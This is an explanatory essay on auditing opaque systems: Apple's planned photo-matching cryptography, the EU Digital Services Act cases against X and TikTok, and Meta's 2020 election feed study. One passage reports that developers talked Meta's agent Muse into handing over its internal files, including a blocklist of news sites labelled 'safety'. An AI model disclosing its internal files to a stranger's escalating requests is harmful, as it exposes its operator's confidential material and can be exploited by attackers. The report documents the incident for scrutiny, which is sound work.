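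Suppose each fingerprint is a number and Apple's secret is 3. Apple blinds every entry on the list by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 47. An entry of 4 becomes 17 (64 − 47), and an entry of 9 becomes 24 (729 − 705). The phone stores only 17 and 24. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret, but Apple used numbers nearly 80 digits long and a different kind of arithmetic, which makes finding the secret infeasible.

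When the owner uploads a photo, the phone computes the photo's fingerprint, which points to one slot in the blinded list. Say the slot contains 17. The phone picks a random number for this photo, say 5. It raises the fingerprint to the fifth power and sends Apple the remainder. It also raises 17 to the fifth power and uses that remainder as the key to encrypt a voucher, a packet that includes a low-resolution copy of the photo.

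| | Listed photo (fingerprint 4) | Dam photo (fingerprint 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Number the phone sends | 37 | 21 |
| Key the phone locks the voucher with | 34 | 34 |
| Number Apple gets by cubing what it received | 34 | 2 |
| Can Apple open the voucher? | Yes | No |

For the listed photo, both sides arrive at 34, because the cube of a fifth power equals the fifth power of a cube. For the dam photo, Apple gets a useless number. The phone can't tell which of the two happened, since it doesn't know the secret. (Apple's protocol adds a second random number for each photo, which the example leaves out.)

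Opening one voucher wouldn't have shown Apple the picture, because a second layer of encryption protected the low-resolution copy and each matching voucher contained only a share of the key. If the threshold were two matches, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share could be a point on that line. Any two points would determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point would leave every key possible. Apple planned to start with a threshold of about 30, which requires a more complicated curve but works the same way. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's staff would have looked at the copies and reported the user to NCMEC if they saw child abuse.

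Apple chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year. Its tests on 100 million ordinary photos had produced three false matches, but to be safe it assumed a rate of one in a million, at which someone with 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average. This calculation covers accidental matches, not deliberately created ones. An attacker could have sent someone 30 doctored pictures, but the victim would have had to save them, and Apple would then have checked them with a second hash and a review by its staff.

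Phones would also have sent dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the real matches below the threshold. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI* refers to a probabilistic analysis that disputes whether the dummies would have hidden that count.

### Apple's safeguards against a political entry

In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, Bellare welcomed the aim but warned that a naive implementation would require scanning everyone's photos. In *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System*, which Apple also published, he required that photos not on the list stay invisible to Apple and that users not learn what is on the list. The second requirement hides a political entry as well as a legitimate one. The mathematics works the same way whatever is on the list, so protection against a bad list had to come from somewhere else.

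Apple's main answer was to count an entry only if at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had submitted it independently. If the woman's government forced its own country's organisation to add the dam photo, Apple's software would drop the entry because no foreign organisation had submitted it. Two allied governments could still arrange for their organisations to submit the same photo, and critics pointed out that many governments already share intelligence. Apple had named only one participating organisation, NCMEC, which gets much of its money from the US government.

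Apple also promised to publish a hash of the blinded list for every version of its operating system, so that users could compare it with the hash shown on their own phones. This would have protected users well against a special list for one dissident or one country, because that list would have had a different hash. It wouldn't have helped against a political image added to the list that Apple distributed to everyone.

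An outside audit was supposed to cover that gap. On Apple's premises, an auditor could verify that the list contained exactly the entries that the organisations had in common. The organisations would confirm what they had submitted without handing over the images. The audit could therefore detect whether Apple or one of its employees had added the dam photo, but not whether an organisation had submitted it by mistake or under pressure, because the auditor never saw what any entry depicted.

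Blocklists do sometimes include things by mistake. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that maintains a blocklist of child sexual abuse pages, added a Wikipedia article because it showed the cover of a 1976 rock album. The charity removed the entry four days later, after a public outcry. People noticed the mistake because they could no longer read the page, but Apple's phones would have given users no visible sign that a photo had matched the list.

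Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed a stricter arrangement in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). Besides publishing a hash of the database, they would make every query fail unless the database matched that hash. They would also let a third party inspect the contents to confirm that they showed only child abuse, though the public would still have to trust the inspector. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that the law is currently an obstacle to such an inspection but expect that this could change relatively easily.

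Apple's remaining defence was review by its own staff. If a dissident's phone held 30 protest photos that were on the list, the reviewers would see that the photos showed protests and, under Apple's policy, would report nothing. Apple also said it would refuse any government demand to extend the list. Fourteen security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, replied in October 2021 that scanning on people's devices creates a capability that governments can demand be extended, whatever the company intends. A law could order Apple to accept one country's list or to forward matches without review. Hashes and audits can't prevent such an order, though an honest audit would make it harder to hide.

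### Why Apple gave up

Even researchers who had built a similar system objected. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, by Kulshrestha and Mayer, studied how to match images in messages that the service can't read. Two weeks after Apple's announcement, the two wrote in the Washington Post that they had concluded their own system was dangerous, because a service could replace the blocklist with a list of any other kind of content.

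Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and dropped the plan in December 2022, saying that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. On the same day it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which keeps Apple from reading them. In August 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy and child safety, gave fuller reasons in a reply to a campaign group that wanted Apple to revive the plan. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". His reasons were largely those critics had given in 2021, and he didn't claim that the cryptography had failed.

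### Letting the public check the list

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) asked how far cryptography could answer the objections. They divided these into distrust of the blocklist and distrust of the software, and designed three additions to systems like Apple's.

**Proof that named groups approved the list.** The groups examine and sign the list of fingerprints. But phones hold only a blinded version, so a signature on the original can't show users that Apple blinded the same list. The operator must therefore prove that the blinded list on the phone is the one the groups approved, without revealing any entry. Anyone who knows the groups' public keys can verify this, whereas under Apple's plan the public would have had to trust an auditor who had visited its premises. Ecosyste.ms' *citp/public-verification*, a record of the code for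 the paper, lists BLS signatures among its components. Software can merge many signatures of this type into one short signature, so extra groups add little to what a phone must download.

**Proof that a particular lawful image is not on the list** can work with Apple's blinding, as an example with the same small numbers as before shows. The woman wants to know whether the dam photo, which has fingerprint 6, is on the list.

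1. When Apple publishes the blinded list, it also publishes the effect of its secret on a public number. The cube of 7 is 343, which leaves 14 after division by 47.
2. On request, Apple blinds the dam photo's fingerprint. The cube of 6 is 216, which leaves 28.
3. Apple adds a zero-knowledge proof that the same secret turns 7 into 14 and 6 into 28. Without it, Apple could simply invent a number that wasn't on the list.
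4. The woman checks the proof and searches the blinded list, which contains 17 and 24. Since 28 is missing, her photo isn't on it.

The proof tells her nothing about the other entries, but it covers only one fingerprint, and a cropped copy of the same photo may have a different one. Apple would also have to issue new proofs whenever the list changed. It could not answer every request, because an offender could then check which images in his own collection were listed. Someone would first have to decide which images are lawful enough to ask about, and a refusal might suggest that an image was listed.

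**Eventual notice of false matches.** Apple's plan never revealed to a user's phone which photos had matched. The third protocol ensures that users eventually hear about false positives, so that wrongly flagged people can complain and outsiders can learn how often the system makes mistakes. The notice has to come late because immediate notice of every match would warn real offenders and help them work out what is on the list. By then, someone may already have looked at the photos.

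Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs. The second proof, at least, is efficient in principle. With a textbook method on curves of the size Apple used, the blinded number and its proof together take about 100 bytes, however long the list is. A longer list takes more time to search, but the search is an ordinary lookup.

The authors also say that technology alone can't resolve either kind of distrust. Cryptography can prove that a group signed, but not that it examined the images carefully or was free to refuse. Few organisations are legally allowed to look at such images, so the public can't just choose more independent groups. Users would also have to trust that the phone's software did only what the protocol described. An altered version could copy every photo to a server without checking the list, and all three proofs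 would remain valid.

### The European dispute over scanning messages

Apple's plan was voluntary, but the European Commission proposed in 2022 letting authorities order providers to search private messages for child abuse material. A new EU centre would maintain the databases of indicators used for the search. If a provider under such an order distrusted an entry, it couldn't protect its users by abandoning the system as Apple did, so public checks on the list would be more important.

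The European Parliament's position of November 2023 excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states' position, agreed in November 2025 after years of deadlock, dropped compulsory scanning and would let providers continue to scan voluntarily. At the end of 2025, Parliament and the member states still had to negotiate a common text. Voluntary scanning relied on a temporary exception to EU rules on the confidentiality of communications. Lawmakers adopted the exception in 2021 and extended it until 3 April 2026. After that date, voluntary scanning needs a further extension or the permanent law.

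### News sites on Muse's "safety blocklist"

Bekavac and Mayer's audit of X mentions a blocklist from Meta's AI agent Muse. The legal reasons for secrecy that apply to images of abuse don't apply to this blocklist. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. A separate system called Sentinel controls Muse's access to the internet and allows an action, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

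Bekavac and Mayer used a copy of Muse's files with a file name dated 24 September. They downloaded it on 26 September, after a user called jonny had posted a link to it on the social network Mastodon, and decoded the entries.

Centrum.cz's *„Pošlu ti svůj svět, pokud mi pošleš tvůj* describes how developers from a group it calls Future Society got an AI agent, Muse, to send them its files. One of them posed as an enthusiastic beginner and offered to trade "worlds" with it. Muse's reasoning described the requests as escalating but concluded that they sounded like honest curiosity, and it sent the files. They included a blocklist with the New York Times, the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Associated Press alongside pornography and spam. When the agent tried to open a blocked address, it got a message that the site was listed for safety reasons and that it should try another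 source. Another 295 publishers, including Fox News and CNN, had agreements and were not on the blocklist.

The two accounts agree on the sites they both name, but they may describe the same copy, which would make them a single piece of evidence. Neither reports any comment from Meta on the list. An agent could invent a short file, but hardly the several gigabytes the developers were discussing with it, so the list probably existed on at least one machine in September. It is less certain whether Meta applied it to all users, or still does.

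The reason for the entries is uncertain too. The exemption for publishers with agreements suggests licensing or fear of lawsuits rather than politics, especially since both Fox News and CNN were exempt. In either case, "safety" would be a misleading explanation to give an agent that looks things up for its user. Users in the United States and Canada can test the claim by asking Muse to open the BBC's website. Apple's design would have made this kind of test impossible for photos.

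## The EU Digital Services Act: audits and data access required by law

X and Apple chose what to disclose. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, takes part of that choice away. It requires operators to describe how they rank content, and the largest must also assess the harm their systems may do, pay for a yearly audit and give data to researchers. These stricter duties apply to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large online platforms or search engines because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission enforces these duties. Each member state also has a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and Ireland's is responsible for most of the big platforms because their European bases are there.

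### Who may see what

| Article | What the operator must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of its recommender system, and why some matter more than others | Everyone |
| 34 and 35 | Assess "systemic risks" every year and take reasonable measures against them | The Commission, and the public in an edited version |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit every year | The Commission, and the public in an edited version |
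| 40(3) | Explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms on request | Regulators |
| 40(12) | Give access to data that is already public on the service | Researchers who meet certain conditions |
| 40(4) | Give access to internal data | Researchers whom a Coordinator has vetted |

Article 27 covers every online platform except the smallest, but it requires little disclosure. A platform has to name the most important criteria, such as replies or viewing time, but does not have to disclose how much weight each one gets. A user of X might learn that replies count for more than likes, but not that they count for 27 times as much.

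The systemic risks in Article 34 include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on elections, public debate, public health and children. The assessment must also cover deliberate manipulation of the service, such as a thousand fake accounts reporting the dam photo as abuse.

The woman who posted the photo would get more from Article 17. If a platform removes or demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules, it must tell the author and give reasons. A platform that demoted her photo as a "harmful rumour" would probably have to explain why, but it would not have to if its recommender system had ranked the photo low only because it predicted that few people would respond.

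### Why the Commission fined X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The investigation had taken two years and found three breaches.

One was the blue checkmark, which Twitter had given to accounts after confirming their identity. X kept the mark's appearance but sold it to anonymous subscribers, and its reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application, according to *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). Users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to find out what the mark now meant. X also makes subscribers' replies more visible, with a bigger boost for those who pay more, and the Commission treated this as part of the deception.

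Another was the archive of advertisements that Article 39 requires. To search X's archive, a user had to pick one country, a period and one advertiser from a list, so anyone who wanted to know who was paying for advertisements that called the dam safe would have had to guess the advertiser first. The search page then checked for a result 100 times at two-second intervals, so every report, even an empty one, took 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A French research institute looked in the archive for the advertisements that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024, and found only 58% of them.

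The breach that matters most to outsiders, and that accounted for €40 million of the fine, concerned researchers. Article 40(12) covers only public data, but nobody can read millions of posts by hand, so researchers need to collect them automatically. X approved no application in the first five months. In May 2024 its approval rate was 4.7%, according to Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. (Fabbri puts the share of rejections at 95.8%, which doesn't quite fit.)

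X had three employees working part-time on applications for data access. They would ask for more information on one point and then reject the application on another. X sometimes took over a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks. It turned away researchers based outside the EU and projects that it did not consider "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU. X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it can hardly have rejected applications to keep the data secret.

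The decision also clarified what Article 40(12) demands:

- A platform may not charge qualifying researchers, or turn them away because they have no university post or live outside the EU.
- If it takes more than two months over an application, that is an unlawful delay.
- It may not forbid qualifying researchers to scrape public posts, which means copying them from the site with software. They don't need its permission first.

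Scraping is convenient for researchers, and it also lets them check the data X gives them against what the site displays. If they relied entirely on X's data, they couldn't tell whether X had left something out. The ruling on scraping is still only the Commission's reading of the Act, however, and X is contesting it in court.

### X's appeals and its promises

heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases at the EU's General Court. X's own two companies brought one, their parent company X.AI Holdings another, and Elon Musk a third, since the Commission had also addressed the decision to him as controlling shareholder. X.AI Holdings makes eight arguments, according to the official notice, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). Among other things, it claims that the Commission relied on evidence it had not disclosed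 to the company, read Article 40(12) too broadly, and fined the company for a period before it existed.

*EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in court. The department argues that the Commission is trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has also asked to take part, because the judgment could change every platform's obligations to researchers.

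X has promised to comply while the cases continue. Its first proposals were inadequate, but the Commission accepted a revised plan in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the plan as an important step. Under the plan, X will provide data free of charge, process applications faster and state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape data. It has six months to make these changes, until about mid-January 2027, and an external auditor will check them.

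The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, was more critical and judged X's plan "overall inadequate", according to Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. The Board considered the changes themselves partly adequate but the auditing arrangements insufficient, as CDE Almería's *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X* explains. X must carry out whatever the auditor recommends.

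In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) objects that the Commission has disclosed too little of the plan for anyone to judge it. Outsiders don't know what the new vetting process will look like, so researchers can only apply and see what happens. Samuel cites a collection of researchers' correspondence with platforms in which no applicant to X had received direct access.

Researchers can also sue platforms for access to data. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, unlimited access to public data until the end of June so that it could study risks around the Hungarian elections. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) stress that the court let researchers sue in the country where they are based. The nonprofit had lost an earlier case over the German elections because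 it waited too long to sue. German judges generally expect applicants in urgent proceedings to act within one or two months, but X's correspondence with researchers requesting data could last longer.

Besides X, the Commission suspects Meta and TikTok of obstructing researchers. It reached preliminary findings against both in October 2025, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*.

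### Asking for internal data

Public posts don't reveal what a platform demoted, or why. Article 40(4) is the route to the internal logs that Ibrahim and Girmay lacked in their audit of TikTok. It has been usable since October 2025, when an online portal for applications opened, and it works in five steps:

1. The researcher applies to a Coordinator, either at home or in the country where the platform has its EU base.
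2. The home Coordinator may give an opinion, but the platform's Coordinator decides.
3. If the answer is yes, that Coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which the platform must either fulfil or contest.
4. The platform can ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets, and the two sides can go to mediation.
5. The researcher agrees to conditions and receives access, which the regulator can later withdraw.

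In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application failed at the second step. Their team of three applied on the day the portal opened. They wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden payments to influencers and political live streams on TikTok seemed to have helped some candidates unfairly. They requested public videos that TikTok's research tool failed to deliver. They also requested internal material, such as posts that users had reported and TikTok's instructions for enforcing its rules.

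The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026, after about 80 working days. The team had failed five of seven criteria. For example, they had not adequately justified the data and periods they wanted, or shown that they could keep the data secure. They had also not proved that they were university researchers. They worked full-time at two Dutch universities, but their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages.

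Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves, because they treated the application like one for a research grant when it is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff. They also defend the strict standard because the data is so sensitive. The standard seems justified for protecting users' privacy, but it means that a small research group without legal staff will struggle to use the right to data access at all.

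By 19 May 2026 the Coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later no applicant had succeeded, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Weller also described the platforms' catalogues of their internal data as superficial, so applicants have to guess which records exist before they can justify requesting them.

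Even after a request is approved, a platform that believes the researcher has no right to any data may have to go to the Irish courts quickly, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Researchers can't rely on data requests to study an election while it is under way.

### Auditors that the platforms pay

Article 37 requires every designated service to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor may enter the premises, see all relevant data and question staff. The article also limits conflicts of interest. For example, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous year. These conditions are stricter than those in TikTok's US arrangement, in which Oracle owns part of the business it inspects. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a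 reason to be lenient.

At least one auditor has nevertheless found against its client two years in a row. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive them to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and again rated the company non-compliant on the protection of minors. The audit made the disagreement public but didn't change the policy. A company that rejects an auditor's recommendation has to explain why, and only the Commission can then force it to act.

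The platforms' risk assessments are weaker evidence because each company describes the dangers of its own service. X is under investigation over sexual images that Grok may have made of people without their consent. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as made elsewhere. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Without the total number of AI-generated videos on TikTok, a reader can't tell what share it labelled.

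Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports measure companies against the Act's list of risks and don't establish whether users are safe. Some of the 2026 reports had not appeared by 1 December.

The value of a recommender system audit depends heavily on how the auditor tested the system. The Commission's audit rules allow experiments on the algorithms themselves. An auditor could read the platform's documents and interview its engineers, create test accounts and record their feeds, or rerun the ranking with one signal removed. Documents and interviews can establish that a company has a policy against demoting political posts, but not that the software follows it. Readers have little reason to believe an audit report that contains only the verdict "compliant" and omits the test, the sample and the result. Platforms change their ranking constantly, so even a good test describes the system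 only as it was that week.

### What the Commission found in TikTok's feed

The Commission has stronger powers than researchers and, unlike a hired auditor, doesn't need the platform's business. On 6 November 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Act by drawing users into "rabbit holes", where the more they watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed supplies (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Earlier findings, in February, concerned features such as notifications and endless scrolling. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) quotes a senior EU official as saying that the new findings concern the algorithm itself.

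TikTok users can press "not interested" to see less of a subject, but the algorithm gives more weight to how long they watch than to what they say they want, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressing the button takes 2 points off a topic's score and watching a video to the end adds 3. A girl who presses the button on one diet video and then watches the next to the end raises the topic's score by 1, so she will get more diet videos even though she asked for fewer.

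Researchers could detect part of this from outside by running a few hundred test accounts, having half of them press the button, and counting the diet videos that follow. But if the button made little difference, they would not know whether TikTok had given it a low weight, whether viewing time had outweighed it, or whether the software had classified the next video under another topic. Article 40(3) lets the Commission ask TikTok to explain which signals the feed uses and how the company tested them.

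The Commission also concluded that TikTok had not adequately assessed the danger beforehand. Experiments with test accounts could not show this, because it depends on what TikTok's staff examined and wrote down.

The Commission thinks TikTok should rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

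TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement to Reuters, reproduced in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company said they distorted the platform's architecture and that users have direct and intuitive control over what they see. TikTok may now inspect the Commission's file and respond. The public has only the two sides' summaries, which disagree about how the software works, and outsiders can't settle that disagreement without seeing the evidence.

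### ChatGPT as a search engine

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Bruns's notes, it got this label because it now searches the web and the Act has no category for very large AI services. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, so around December 2026.

OpenAI will then have to assess the systemic risks of the service, take measures against them and pay for a yearly audit. It must also explain its algorithms to regulators, give researchers access to data, keep a public archive of advertisements and offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The risk assessment should cover false claims about elections, including any that a campaign such as the Pravda network has planted for the software to find.

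The Act was designed with websites in mind, and some of its provisions fit a chatbot badly. Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, but ChatGPT normally shows each answer to only one person. Article 27 is written for online platforms, so OpenAI may not have to state its main ranking parameters. It is also unclear how far the Act's duties extend to answers that the model writes without a search. No provision expressly requires OpenAI to publish ChatGPT's system prompt, although regulators could ask about it when they request an explanation.

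Article 40(4) looks more promising in principle, because vetted researchers could use it to request the retrieval records that were missing from the studies of the Pravda network. However, they would have to go through the procedure that nobody had completed by September.

### The charge of censorship

Republicans on the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives regard the Act as a tool of censorship. On 28 January 2026 the committee published the decision against X, which the Republicans said they had obtained by subpoena, and called it "the EU's full secret censorship decision". The committee claimed that the Commission wanted X to hand over coveted internal data. ADF International, a conservative legal organisation that supports X's appeal, also calls the Act a censorship law in the title of *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026).

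The decision is poor evidence for the charge because the three breaches concern a misleading badge, a defective advertising archive and access to public posts, not a failure to delete anything. Marsh and Seiling also reply that the committee confused two kinds of data, since the researchers wanted posts that anyone can see on X. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that the EU has a sovereign right to make laws that protect its citizens and that it enforces them objectively.

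The charge is stronger against Articles 34 and 35. These require platforms to reduce "negative effects on civic discourse", a phrase broad enough to cover lawful speech, and the Commission judges whether a platform has done enough. A company facing a fine of up to 6% of its turnover might demote the dam photo as a possible rumour to be safe. In the TikTok case, the Commission is already asking the company to change how it ranks videos, most of which are legal.

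If a regulator made a platform disable viewing time as a signal, this would affect videos on every subject without favouring any opinion, whereas an instruction to demote one subject would favour some opinions. The Act also counts harm to freedom of expression among the risks that platforms must reduce, and Peers notes that a platform can be banned, in essence, only if it refuses to remove illegal content and a court is involved. These limits matter, but they don't prevent informal pressure or stop platforms from being cautious without an order. Records of what platforms demoted, and when, would be the best evidence of whether this happens, so people who suspect the Act of causing censorship have as much reason as anyone to want Article 40(4) to work.

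### Who checks the Commission

The Commission investigates platforms, decides whether they have broken the law and sets any fine. It also withholds most of its evidence. Fabbri describes a general presumption against disclosing what the Commission collects, including the platforms' answers to its questions.

When the Commission fined X, it published a press release but not the decision. Alaphilippe (2026) writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that his organisation, EU DisinfoLab, formally requested the text in early January. The House committee published its copy before the Commission released one. The Commission then defended its refusal by citing companies' commercial interests and saying that publication could make them less willing to cooperate. It had still not published the decision on 30 March 2026, although the Act requires it to publish a non-confidential version of such decisions.

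The public therefore first read the reasoning in a copy that the Commission's opponents had released. The redactions in that copy removed most of the numbers on researchers' applications but left in the approval rate for May 2024. That rate, the 4.7% cited in every account of the case, may be public only because of an oversight.

Several bodies can check the Commission, but each has limits. The EU courts can annul its decisions and will have to consider X.AI Holdings' complaint about undisclosed evidence. But they act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, and a judgment can take years. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reprimanded the Commission in 2025 for its slow and opaque proceedings, but can't force it to publish anything. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that is far too drastic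 a response to a failure to publish a document. The Board of national regulators only advises, and the Commission accepted X's plan despite the Board's criticism.

Journalists and campaign groups don't always get answers to their questions. When someone asked whether X had paid its €120 million fine, the Commission replied that X was cooperating. When asked again, the Commission said it was not in the habit of discussing financial transactions with private businesses.

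## The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study: measuring a system that changes

Even a careful audit can mislead if the operator changes the system during the audit. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, let academics test alternative feeds on tens of thousands of users around the US presidential election. Partway through, it took emergency measures against election falsehoods, which changed the ordinary feed the academics were using as their baseline.

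### Independence by permission

Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) proposed the project to Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, and 15 more academics joined them. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics proposed the questions and designs, Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what the papers said. Facebook (2020) also promised that the researchers would register their plans and hypotheses in advance, so that people could check that nobody had hidden a result.

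Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project. The academics took no money from the company. They could have had the raw data if they had become temporary employees, as academics who work with social media companies often do. Instead, they checked the code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but never had individual users' records on their own computers.

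Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed the project for three years and sat in on 350 online meetings. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner considers the research trustworthy but calls it "independence by permission" and doesn't recommend it as a model. Meta didn't let the academics invent new kinds of feed. It also refused to give one team individual data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Academics may therefore never hear of a change to the system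 that they have no reason to ask about.

### Three months of newest posts first

Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues led the experiment on feed ranking. In August 2020, Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), US adults who consented could answer five surveys, share their activity on the platform and let the researchers track their other internet use. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the sample was more than twenty thousand Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users.

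From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the usual algorithm. The participants were heavy users. Those who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user in the US, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. So the chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). It also changed what they saw:

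| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

After three months, the researchers found no significant difference in participants' political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarization (dislike of the other party and its supporters). Stroud and Tucker said they didn't know why. Three months may be too short, or people may get political information from too many other sources.

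Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed that the academics had full independence. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, said the studies added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone cause harmful affective polarization". Wagner told Hendrix that parts of Clegg's statement went beyond what the papers showed.

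### Sixty-three emergency measures

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues published a letter in *Science* titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed during the study, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. The changes were meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud.

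Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset, which records how often users viewed links to news sites. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sites fell by around 24% in a period from election day, 3 November 2020, to 8 March 2021. That period included 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. (The 68.8% in the table is the same gap, expressed as how much more the chronological feed contained.) Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable portion of this gap. They don't calculate how much, but we can estimate it roughly. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, an equally long algorithmic feed had 59. If the measures cut untrustworthy posts in the algorithmic feed by 24% on 51 of the 91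 days, that feed would have had about 68 without them, and the gap would have been 32%. If the measures had applied on all 91 days, the gap without them would have been 22%.

On either assumption, Facebook's usual algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. But the calculation treats two different metrics as the same. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, whereas Guess and colleagues counted every post from sources that had repeatedly broken Meta's misinformation rules. The calculation also assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological feed.

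The public doesn't know what most of the 63 measures did or when they applied. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, based on a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee on the attack of 6 January 2021. Under "proportional demotion", Facebook reduced a post's distribution by a percentage equal to its software's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement. If a platform treated rumours this way, the photo of the cracked dam, which scored 0.72, would lose 72% of its distribution. Facebook stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud on 30 November. It dropped proportional demotion in early December and restored it after the attack. The control group's feed therefore changed at least twice before the experiment ended.

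These dates only partly match the reanalysis, in which exposure to untrustworthy sites stayed lower until March, although Facebook had suspended several of the known measures in December. Some of the other 51 measures may explain this, but so might a change in the news or in what people posted.

### What the experiment still shows

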